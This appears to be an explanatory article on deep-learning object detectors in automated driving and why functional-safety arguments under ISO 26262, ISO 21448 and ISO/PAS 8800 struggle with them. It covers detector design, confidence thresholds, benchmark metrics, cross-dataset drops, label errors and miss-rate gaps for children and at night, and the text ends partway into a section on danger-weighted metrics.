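# Object detection by deep learning in automated driving and the difficulty of arguing that it is functionally safe

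## How object detectors work and what a functional safety argument has to show

Object detection means locating and classifying the objects in an image or other sensor recording. In an automated vehicle, the detector takes data from cameras, radar or lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) and returns a list of pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Current detectors are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with danger from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The car industry applies it to brakes, steering and airbags under the international standard ISO 26262, and now has to apply it to vehicles that steer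 and brake based on a detector's output.

An invented case shows the difficulty. An automated car is driving at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. With half a second of delay and firm braking (7 m/s²), the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it has roughly 1.4 seconds to detect her. In the camera image she fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The detector finds a candidate in the right place and scores it 0.28 for "person", but the software discards every candidate below 0.30. Because the next images look much like the first, the score stays near 0.28 and the car does not brake.

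The fault is hard to identify. The camera met its specification, the processor executed every instruction correctly, the weights were the ones the developers had released, and a reviewer would have found no mistake in the code. The fault could lie in the threshold, though with a threshold of 0.25 the same car might brake for shadows, or in the training images, though no document specified how many people in dark coats they should contain.

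### From an image to a list of objects

Most detectors of the past decade follow the same sequence of steps. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) sets out this sequence to find at which step objects are missed. The first step is feature extraction. A convolutional network, called the backbone, slides small learned filters over the image to produce feature maps, which are coarser grids in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers about the patch of image around it. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify photographs. Most add a feature pyramid, which supplies maps at several scales so that the features can represent both a nearby lorry and a distant child.

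The detector then needs candidate regions. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, or anchors, at every position of the feature map, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, so an image has about 21,600 anchors. A small network gives each anchor an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether it contains an object of any class, and only the few hundred with the best scores go forward. Detectors that filter anchors this way are called two-stage detectors. One-stage detectors skip the filtering and treat every anchor as a candidate. On an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 candidates for the two-stage Faster R-CNN and 163,206 for RetinaNet, a one-stage detector.

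Engineers compare boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box for the woman has the right size but is 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the combined area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. At 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.45. Ren and colleagues used IoU to label anchors for training. An anchor was a positive example if its IoU with a real object was above 0.7, and a negative example if its IoU with every object was below 0.3. They left most of the anchors in between out of training.

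An anchor rarely fits well, so the next step refines it. The network outputs four numbers that move and stretch the box in proportion to its size:

*t*ₓ = (*x* − *x*ₐ) / *w*ₐ and *t*_w = log(*w* / *w*ₐ),

where *x* and *w* are the centre and width of the refined box, *x*ₐ and *w*ₐ those of the anchor, and two more equations do the same for the vertical direction. Take an anchor 64 pixels wide with its centre at 300. Outputs of 0.25 and −0.47 move the centre to 316 and shrink the width to 40, the width of the woman in the image.

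In parallel, a classifier gives each candidate a score for every class on a fixed list (person, car, bicycle) and for "background", which covers everything else. The confidence threshold then removes candidates whose highest object score falls below it. Miller and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 in their experiments, which would have removed the woman at 0.28.

The remaining boxes often include several around the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It ranks the boxes of one class by score and deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much, typically with an IoU above 0.5. Two people walking side by side can overlap that much in the image, and the box around one of them is then deleted. Suppression is thus one of several steps at which the detector can miss an object.

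Programmers wrote the anchors, the threshold and the suppression rule, and another programmer can review them line by line. But the detector uses its weights to classify a patch of pixels as a person, and nothing in the program describes a person in terms a reviewer could check.

### Transformers, lidar, occupancy and production systems

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor duplicate removal. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can influence every other. It has a fixed number of slots, far more than the objects in a usual image, and each slot returns either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with a different prediction, choosing the pairing with the best overall match in class probability and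 box error. Duplicates are left unpaired and count as errors, so the network learns to avoid them. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall. It did better on large objects but worse on small ones, which in a road scene include pedestrians still far enough away for the car to brake in time.

Convolutional detectors remain common. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most of them still rely on non-maximum suppression. YOLO26 works without it and takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics card, depending on model size. They also report that in earlier YOLO models, an object smaller than the spacing of the detector's finest grid could be assigned no positive training examples, so the network learned nothing from it. YOLO26 guarantees such objects some positive examples. All these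 designs still get the class and the score from learned weights, and someone still has to decide which scores to act on.

Lidar detectors take a cloud of 3D points as input. They usually sort the points into small cells or vertical columns, run a network over the resulting grid, and return 3D boxes. IoU is computed on the volumes of the boxes or on the boxes seen from above. Lidar measures distance directly and darkness affects it little, but a distant pedestrian may return only a handful of points, and these carry almost none of the colour and texture that a camera records.

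Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small volumes and estimates whether each one is occupied, instead of producing a list of objects. According to 42how's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022), Tesla adopted this method because box detectors used a fixed rectangle for each category, could not represent overhanging obstacles, and could not handle objects outside the training set. More recent work looks for representations that need less computation. For example, *GaussianFlowOcc* (Boeder et al., 2025) replaces the dense grid with a sparse set of three-dimensional Gaussian blobs. An occupancy network can in principle detect an overturned trailer without having a class for it. However, it can still miss a person by marking the space they occupy as empty, and it can still produce false positives.

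Production systems differ a good deal. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, fits its sixth-generation vehicle with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and says its newest radar gives more time to recognise objects in rain and snow (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects together with richer internal features. Other networks predict what road users will do and propose a path, and a separate onboard layer checks that path. Tesla uses a single end-to-end network, according to an October 2025 presentation by its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports that the network works directly on camera images, and Teslarati also lists navigation maps and data on the car's motion as inputs. Such a network produces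 a list of objects at most as a by-product, so if it misses a pedestrian, an investigator may have no object list in which to find the omission.

### Misses, false positives and the threshold

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its output with hand-drawn boxes. A detection counts as a true positive if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object not already matched to another detection. Any other detection is a false positive, and any object left without a match is a miss, or false negative. Under this rule, a box for the woman that sits 15 pixels to one side, with an IoU of 0.45, counts as both a miss and a false positive, although a car would very probably brake for it.

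Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

As an invented example, suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.30, the detector finds 90 of them and reports 10 that do not exist, so precision and recall are both 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds the woman at 0.28 and two other pedestrians, which raises recall to 0.93. But it also adds 21 false detections of shadows, posters and bollards, and precision falls to 93/124, or 0.75. A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision, and people will not buy a car that does so several times a day. Lowering the threshold further adds even more false detections for each extra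 pedestrian found. No practical threshold can recover a pedestrian who scores lower than thousands of harmless patches of road.

The usual summary measure for a detector is mean average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall for all thresholds, averaged over classes. A car drives with one threshold, or one per class, and mean average precision does not show how many pedestrians the detector misses at that setting. A score of 0.28 can be read as a 28% probability that a candidate is a person only if a check against data has shown that the scores behave like probabilities, and a check on daytime images may not hold at dusk.

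### Hazards, integrity levels and the safety case

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) includes in this scope both random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that wears out, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or production. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard, quotes its definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. On a strict reading, a danger not caused by a malfunction is not a hazard under ISO 26262.

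Work on a new function begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers identify possible malfunctions at the level of the whole vehicle, combine each with driving situations, and rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the likelihood of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). When every rating is at least 1, the table amounts to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and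 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary good practice is enough.

If the detector misses a pedestrian, an unbraked impact at 50 km/h can easily kill her, so the severity is S3. A car in a city meets pedestrians on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is driving, and the pedestrian cannot be counted on to jump clear, so the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. With an attentive driver at the wheel, the engineers might argue for C2 or C1, which would lower the level to ASIL C or B for the same miss by the same detector.

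The HARA also produces safety goals, each with an ASIL. In this example, a goal might be "the vehicle shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path". Engineers break each goal down into requirements on the camera, the detector, the planning software and the brakes, and the ASIL determines how strict the design rules, reviews and tests for each must be. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The safety case has to show that the detector misses pedestrians rarely enough, and in harmless enough circumstances, for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

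The best-known numerical target in ISO 26262 is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour of operation for ASIL D. ISO ties such targets to hardware safety requirements because random failures come from physical wear and chance, so a manufacturer can observe many copies of a part and calculate a rate per hour. A detector that misses an object, by contrast, returns the same 0.28 every time it gets the same image with the same weights, in every car of the fleet, whatever the car's age. How often such misses happen depends on how often the fleet meets such scenes, and so on streets, weather and coats. The standard's usual approach to systematic failures would fit better. As itemis' *Functional safety* explains, engineers assess hardware failures by probability and tackle systematic faults through disciplined process, suitable methods and verification. The approach to systematic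 faults supplies no failure rate, however, and it depends on the assumption that a careful process would have found the mistake.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 deliberately left out the nominal performance of electronic systems, or how well they do their job when nothing is broken, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Vocabulary*. ISO (2022) covers this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). According to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, and it gives machine learning as an example.

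The newer standard has its own chain of causes, which starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the specification or performance of a component. When a triggering condition activates this weakness, the component produces a wrong output, which the standard calls an "output insufficiency", and this can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. For the woman at dusk, the insufficiency is the detector's weak response to dark clothing in poor light, the triggering condition is her coat against that street at that hour, the wrong output is the missing entry in the list, and the hazardous behaviour is the failure to brake. Any of these steps can occur without leading to the next. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector that encounters an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. If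 it classifies the sign as a different one that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still behaves correctly.

ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them apart because they call for different measures. In practice the border runs through the middle of ordinary cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause, and applying its scheme to a single missed pedestrian gives results like these:

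| Why the detector missed her | What it is | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The light sensor has lost sensitivity | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A firmware crash stops the image stream | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| Fog scatters the light | Performance limit with an outside trigger | ISO 21448 |
| The training images held few people like her | Functional insufficiency of the network | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
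| A cracked lens lets in moisture and mists over | Fault and environment together | Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the last standard in the table and the industry's first attempt to write rules for the learned part. It extends both older standards to systems built with AI, adding a life cycle for developing them, a model of how their errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in use. The other standards still cover hazard analysis. Which of the three standards a product needs depends on its sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that estimates battery charge, whereas a camera-based pedestrian detector falls under all three.

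ISO states in the document that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, given the range of applications and the pace of change, and asks each project to build its own assurance argument. ISO also notes that the document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, and already lists it for revision. The older standard, ISO 26262, offers less guidance. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked which standards address five known limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and listed none of them as addressed by ISO 26262.

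### Four premises of the classical argument

A safety case in the style of ISO 26262 works well for airbag controllers because they have certain properties, four of which matter for object detectors.

A functional safety argument assumes that developers can refine a safety goal into more and more precise requirements until a tester can check each one. For the requirement "detect pedestrians", the next level of detail would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify a vehicle's operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is meant for, in unlimited detail, because at the level of pixels the combinations are practically endless. The domain also changes. Electric scooters arrived after many training sets were complete, and a detector trained on those sets would generally class scooter riders as pedestrians.

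**Dangerous failures come from identifiable faults.** An engineer who finds a wrong line of code can correct it and show that the correction works. The score of 0.28, however, came from millions of weights acting together. Retraining with more pictures of dark coats may raise it, but may also lower the score of a cyclist elsewhere.

**The rate of the remaining failures can be bounded.** For hardware, the bound comes from the failure rates of the parts. ISO 21448 also allows numerical acceptance criteria. ISO's example is one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A developer then has to show that the system meets this figure on roads it has not yet driven.

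A safety argument that relies on backup channels has to show that they do not fail together. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between redundant components, each developed to a lower ASIL, provided the components are sufficiently independent. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If the lidar detector also misses one in ten of the pedestrians the camera detector misses, perhaps because heavy rain degrades both sensors or because both training sets lacked the same kind of person, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times as many. ISO calls this a common cause failure and illustrates a version of it with two temperature sensors that monitor each other. When both drift the same way, the difference between their readings stays small and the comparison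 raises no alarm.

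## Benchmark tests on labelled images and what their scores leave out

A developer who wants to know how often a detector misses pedestrians usually begins with a benchmark, a public collection of images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest. Developers train the detector on one part, choose its settings on a second (the validation set) and measure it on a third (the test set). Some organisers keep the test labels secret, so developers upload their detections and a server scores them. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) note in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* that EuroCity Persons, a benchmark with over 200,000 labelled people from 31 European cities, also limits how often a team may submit. With unlimited attempts, a team could keep whichever version happened to suit the test images.

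Driving benchmarks differ in location, conditions and sensors. CityPersons consists of street scenes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. The older Caltech benchmark comes from ten hours of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. BDD100K includes scenes at night and in rain and snow. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 provide lidar recordings labelled with three-dimensional boxes.

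### Average precision

Average precision summarises how well a detector ranks real objects above false ones. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five detections. The evaluator sorts them by score and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall at each step:

| Score | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
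| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each pedestrian found adds a quarter to the recall, and the evaluator weights that quarter by the precision at that point:

average precision = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69

The last term is zero because no detection matches the fourth pedestrian at any threshold. If the false detection at 0.70 had scored 0.50 instead, the average precision would be 0.75, although the detector would have found and missed the same pedestrians.

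Two conventions are common, and their scores are not comparable. One uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The other, which comes from the COCO benchmark, repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. A box for the woman at dusk that sits 10 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.6, counts as a success under the first convention. Under the second, it succeeds at three thresholds and misses at seven. One good detector can therefore score 0.88 under the first convention and another 0.40 under the second.

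### Log-average miss rate

Pedestrian benchmarks mostly use a different summary, the log-average miss rate. The miss rate is one minus recall. Evaluators first set the confidence threshold so that the detector produces 0.01 false positives per image, and record the miss rate. They repeat this at eight higher levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to one false positive per image, and take the geometric mean:

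log-average miss rate = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) / 9]

where *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the nine miss rates. With only three levels and miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, the result would be 10%. Lower is better.

The range of false-positive rates matters for a safety argument. A detector that processes ten images per second and produces 0.01 false positives per image reports a non-existent person every ten seconds. At one false positive per image, it reports ten every second. Software that tracks objects from image to image can discard many of these, but much of the average still comes from settings that produce too many false positives for use in a car.

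Evaluators also restrict which pedestrians count. They usually use the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels high in the image and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments date from 2022, lists the CityPersons scores of ten detectors. The best of them, F2DNet, had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on people who were less than 65% visible. For CSP, an older detector, the two figures were 11.0% and 49.3%. Press releases and rankings normally quote the figure for the reasonable subset, which excludes people who are largely hidden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

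### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels high. They reported miss rates at fixed confidence thresholds, which is closer to how a car uses a detector than an average over many thresholds. Five of the eight show the range:

| Detector | Missed at threshold 0.25 | Missed at 0.50 | Missed at 0.75 |
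|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| CSP | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The columns show how much the share of people missed depends on the choice of threshold. YOLOv12-X, a general detector from 2025 with no special training on pedestrians, missed about one in five people at a threshold of 0.25 and half at 0.75. The columns do not rank the detectors fairly, because a score of 0.50 means something different in each detector and the false positives at each threshold are missing.

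Occlusion raised the miss rate most when it hid the lower body, as parked cars typically do. At a threshold of 0.25, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. A person crossing the road in front of a car is normally seen from the side. The differences kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded everyone smaller than 110 pixels, so the small size of distant people does not explain them.

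Detectors that use lidar still miss many objects. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, tested three systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, found 60% of the labelled cars on nuScenes with a precision of 0.86, and 43% of the trucks. On Argoverse 2 it found 56% of the cars and 30% of the trucks. Two lidar-only systems found more of the nuScenes cars, 67% and 70%, but produced more than ten times as many false tracks. All three ran with a score threshold of 0.1, which, as Kaul and colleagues note, puts differently calibrated detectors at different points of the trade-off between misses and false positives. They counted an object as found only if the detection lay within two metres of its centre, so some of the trucks counted as missed were probably detected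 in slightly the wrong place.

### Two detectors with five misses each

Suppose two detectors each find 95 of 100 pedestrians, with the same number of false positives at the same places in the confidence ranking. Detector A misses five people on the far pavement who are walking away from the road, while detector B misses five people standing in the vehicle's own lane, 25 metres ahead. Both have a recall of 0.95 and a miss rate of 5%. Their average precision is identical because the calculation uses only the order of hits and false positives. A car using detector A could drive past all five people without detecting them and cause no harm. If a car using detector B needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, it has 0.3 seconds to detect each person before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

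Feifel and colleagues measured how much this matters on real images. They defined a safety-critical pedestrian as one who is clearly visible and within the stopping distance of an automatic emergency brake:

*d* = 6 m + *v*²/(2*μg*) + *v t*

The 6 metres are a safety margin plus the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction of the road, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the processing time. For 30 km/h, a slippery road (*μ* = 0.3) and 0.4 seconds, they obtained 22 metres. At that distance, a pedestrian is about 190 pixels high in a CityPersons image. Someone 50 pixels high, the minimum for the reasonable subset, would be more than 80 metres away. Only 348 of the 1,617 clearly visible pedestrians in the validation images were within 22 metres, so the usual score mostly reflects how well a detector finds people in the background.

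Feifel and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors changed with the choice of pedestrians. They trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. On the reasonable subset, MDLA-UP-34 came second with an average of 10.5% and FPN-ResNet-50 came last with 11.6%. They then counted only nearby pedestrians, and treated a detection as a false positive only if it had nothing to do with any real person. On this measure FPN-ResNet-50 came second with 1.9% and MDLA-UP-34 came last with 2.8%, and their confidence intervals only just touch. A team choosing between these two by the usual ranking would have rejected FPN-ResNet-50, the better one for braking.

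They also looked for a usable threshold, the highest one at which a detector missed as few nearby pedestrians as it could. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one of the 348 nearby pedestrians even with the threshold at 0.01, which lets almost every candidate through. The lowest rate of unrelated false detections at a usable threshold was 0.48 per image, or about one for every two images. Most of the detectors could therefore find every pedestrian within braking distance in this validation set, but the rest of the car would have to handle the false alarms.

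### The same detector on another dataset

A benchmark score describes performance on images from the same collection as the training images. Hasan and colleagues tested in 2020 what happens without this advantage. They trained pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, tested them on Caltech, and compared the results with those of detectors trained on Caltech itself. The figures are log-average miss rates on Caltech:

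| Detector | Trained on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| BGCNet (for pedestrians) | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP (for pedestrians) | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7% | 11.8% |

When trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the two specialised detectors had more than double their previous miss rates, and the detector that did best when trained on Caltech fell behind Cascade R-CNN. CityPersons is the more varied of the two collections, so poor training data is an unlikely cause. Hasan and colleagues blamed design choices tuned to one benchmark, such as the shapes of the anchors. To support this, they ran Faster R-CNN on an older backbone with and without such adaptations to pedestrians. On Caltech test images, the adaptations cut the miss rate from 12.2% to 8.7% when the training images also came from Caltech, but raised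 it from 17.6% to 21.1% when the training images came from CityPersons. Every detector trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons had a miss rate above 36%.

*Pedestrian Detection* (2022) stresses that detectors generalise poorly between EuroCity Persons and CityPersons, even though the two datasets are similar in camera position, image resolution and region. In the 2020 experiments, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.9% on EuroCity Persons when trained on that dataset and 17.4% when trained on CityPersons.

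Newer detectors show the same weakness. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a YOLOv7 model trained on 6,000 images from KITTI, a German driving benchmark. Its average precision for pedestrians was 88.0 out of 100 on other KITTI images but 11.1 on BDD100K, where a model trained on BDD100K reached 67.3. Models trained on BDD100K transferred better, scoring 64.1 on KITTI in one experiment and 49.0 in another that used 8,000 images. The network started from random weights and had few training images by industrial standards, so production detectors probably lose less accuracy on a new dataset.

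Bhowmick and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss with computer-generated pedestrians. Adding 6,000 synthetic images to the KITTI training set raised the score on KITTI from 88.0 to 91.7. The same remedy lowered a lidar detector's score from 48.0 to about 45 on KITTI, and from 34.4 to 27.5 on A2D2, a dataset from Audi. They attribute the drop to the geometry of the point clouds, which depends on the lidar's type, mounting and point density. If they are right, a manufacturer that moves the lidar on a new car model cannot simply reuse the old test results.

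A cross-dataset test changes the camera, city, weather and labelling rules all at once, unlike experiments that add artificial fog or blur to an image. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to separate the effect of the labelling rules from the rest. They trained detectors on either Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images, or BDD100K and tested them on the other. Average precision on the stricter COCO scale was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other, compared with 0.402 and 0.298 for detectors tested on their own dataset. They then had a language model map each predicted class to the most similar class name in the other dataset, so that a detector wouldn't be penalised for using a different word. The cross-dataset scores rose only to 0.287 and 0.040, so most of the loss must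 come from the images or from where annotators draw their boxes. People can see differences between the images too, since 78 volunteers shown pairs from four datasets judged correctly in 84% of cases whether both came from the same one.

A safety case that relies on a benchmark score also needs an argument that the test images represent the operational design domain. That argument is hard to base on resemblance alone, because Hasan and colleagues found quite different miss rates on two sets of European street scenes that looked alike to the people who chose them.

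### Errors in the labels

All these scores are calculated as if the hand-drawn boxes were correct. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, shows Caltech images in which the annotators marked someone walking in an enclosed sky corridor and someone sitting down as pedestrians. A detector that ignores the person in the corridor behaves sensibly for a car but is scored as having missed a pedestrian. Hasan and colleagues ran all their Caltech experiments on a newer set of annotations.

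The rules for selecting which people count towards the score can also go wrong. The reasonable subset relies on a visibility figure that evaluators calculate from a box around the whole person and another around the visible part. Feifel and colleagues found that this calculation mistakenly excluded some pedestrians, including one standing directly in front of the vehicle. A detector could have missed that person without lowering its score.

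Pedestrians whom the annotators overlook do more harm to a safety argument than labels on things that are not pedestrians. If the annotators fail to notice a man in dark clothes under a tree, a detector that also fails to notice him is not charged with a miss, and a detector that finds him is charged with a false positive. Since the same annotators usually label the training images, the detector may also learn to treat such people as background. Label errors also limit how low a miss rate a test can confirm. If 5 in 1,000 pedestrian labels mark something else, a perfect detector will show a miss rate of 0.5%. Even a test with enough images to reveal much rarer misses would need its labels checked first.

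### Children, women at night and skin tone

Average scores over all pedestrians mostly reflect performance on adults in daylight. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) added labels for age, gender and skin tone to 8,311 images from four test sets, with two annotators judging each person independently. They ran eight detectors on the images, four general and four specialised in pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

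The gap between adults and children was largest, in relative terms, for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the adult rate. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so the miss rate for everyone together works out at 5.9%. A reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the detector missed more than a quarter of the children.

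Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are small. Children had small bounding boxes, as did the people whom all the detectors missed. The study did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so some of the gap may have other causes, such as the scarcity of children in the training data. For a hazard analysis, the cause matters less than which people the detector misses. A detector that misses a quarter of the children needs a separate safety argument before a car relies on it near a primary school, and 591 children are a small sample on which to base one. At night, the miss rate was 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, but the sample included only about 70 children.

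The differences by gender were small by day. At night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and six of the eight showed a significant gap. For skin tone, Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, with miss rates of 30.2% for light-skinned and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians. However, three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The skin-tone labels came only from BDD100K and covered 789 dark-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Wilson and colleagues found the opposite, with 2.8% lower precision for dark-skinned people in low light. On this evidence, a developer cannot assume a skin-tone gap in either direction and would have to measure it for each detector.

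### Searching for misses in risky frames

Testers can search directly for dangerous cases that average scores may hide. Fabian Hüger of Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, proposed a procedure for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (2026). Hüger first asked a language model for situations in which a camera might miss pedestrians, then reduced the answers by hand to six "risk slices". Each slice is weighted by how severe a miss would be, how often the situation arises, how hard it is for the detector and how easily people would overtrust the system. Possible occlusion by a vehicle has the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and motion blur (0.05). A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to.

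Hüger applied this to a small detector, YOLOv8n, on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset. He selected 200 frames at random, 200 with a simple manual rule, and the 200 with the highest risk scores. The share of frames with a "critical failure" was 34.0% in the random set, 35.0% in the manual set and 98.5% in the risk-guided set.

The miss rate per pedestrian, however, fell from 95.5% in the random set to 87.3% in the risk-guided one. Both results are possible because a frame counts as a critical failure if it belongs to at least one risk slice and the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and so could not count. The expected rate for a random selection was therefore at most about 37%, and the observed 34.0% is close to that limit. The 200 frames with the highest risk scores all belong to a slice, so all of them could count. If the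 random set had the same proportion of slice frames as the whole pool, about 93% of its slice frames contained a miss, compared with 98.5% in the risk-guided set. Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% therefore comes from selecting frames that belong to a risk slice.

The selected frames also contain more pedestrians, so the detector is more likely to miss at least one in each frame. Three of the six slices (occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds) depend on the detector's own output. If the detector finds nobody in a daylight frame with ten pedestrians, the frame gets none of these three tags and probably a risk score of zero. Hüger acknowledges this dependence and attributes the lower miss rate to the larger number of frames in which the detector found at least one person. He describes the figures as a measure of how productive an audit is and warns against reading them as estimates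 of robustness.

The method can still help testers who can inspect only a limited number of frames by hand, since 197 of 200 inspected frames would show a miss in a situation that engineers had marked as risky. Hüger also asks testers to state which slices they have barely covered, which a safety case could do with little effort. In his own selection, two of the 200 frames were night scenes and none had glare, so the results are no evidence about either condition. However, the procedure does not check whether a missed pedestrian was near the car's path.

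### Weighing a miss by its danger

Several groups have proposed metrics that include the position and motion of the missed object. The simplest uses the time to collision:

TTC = *R* / Δ*v*

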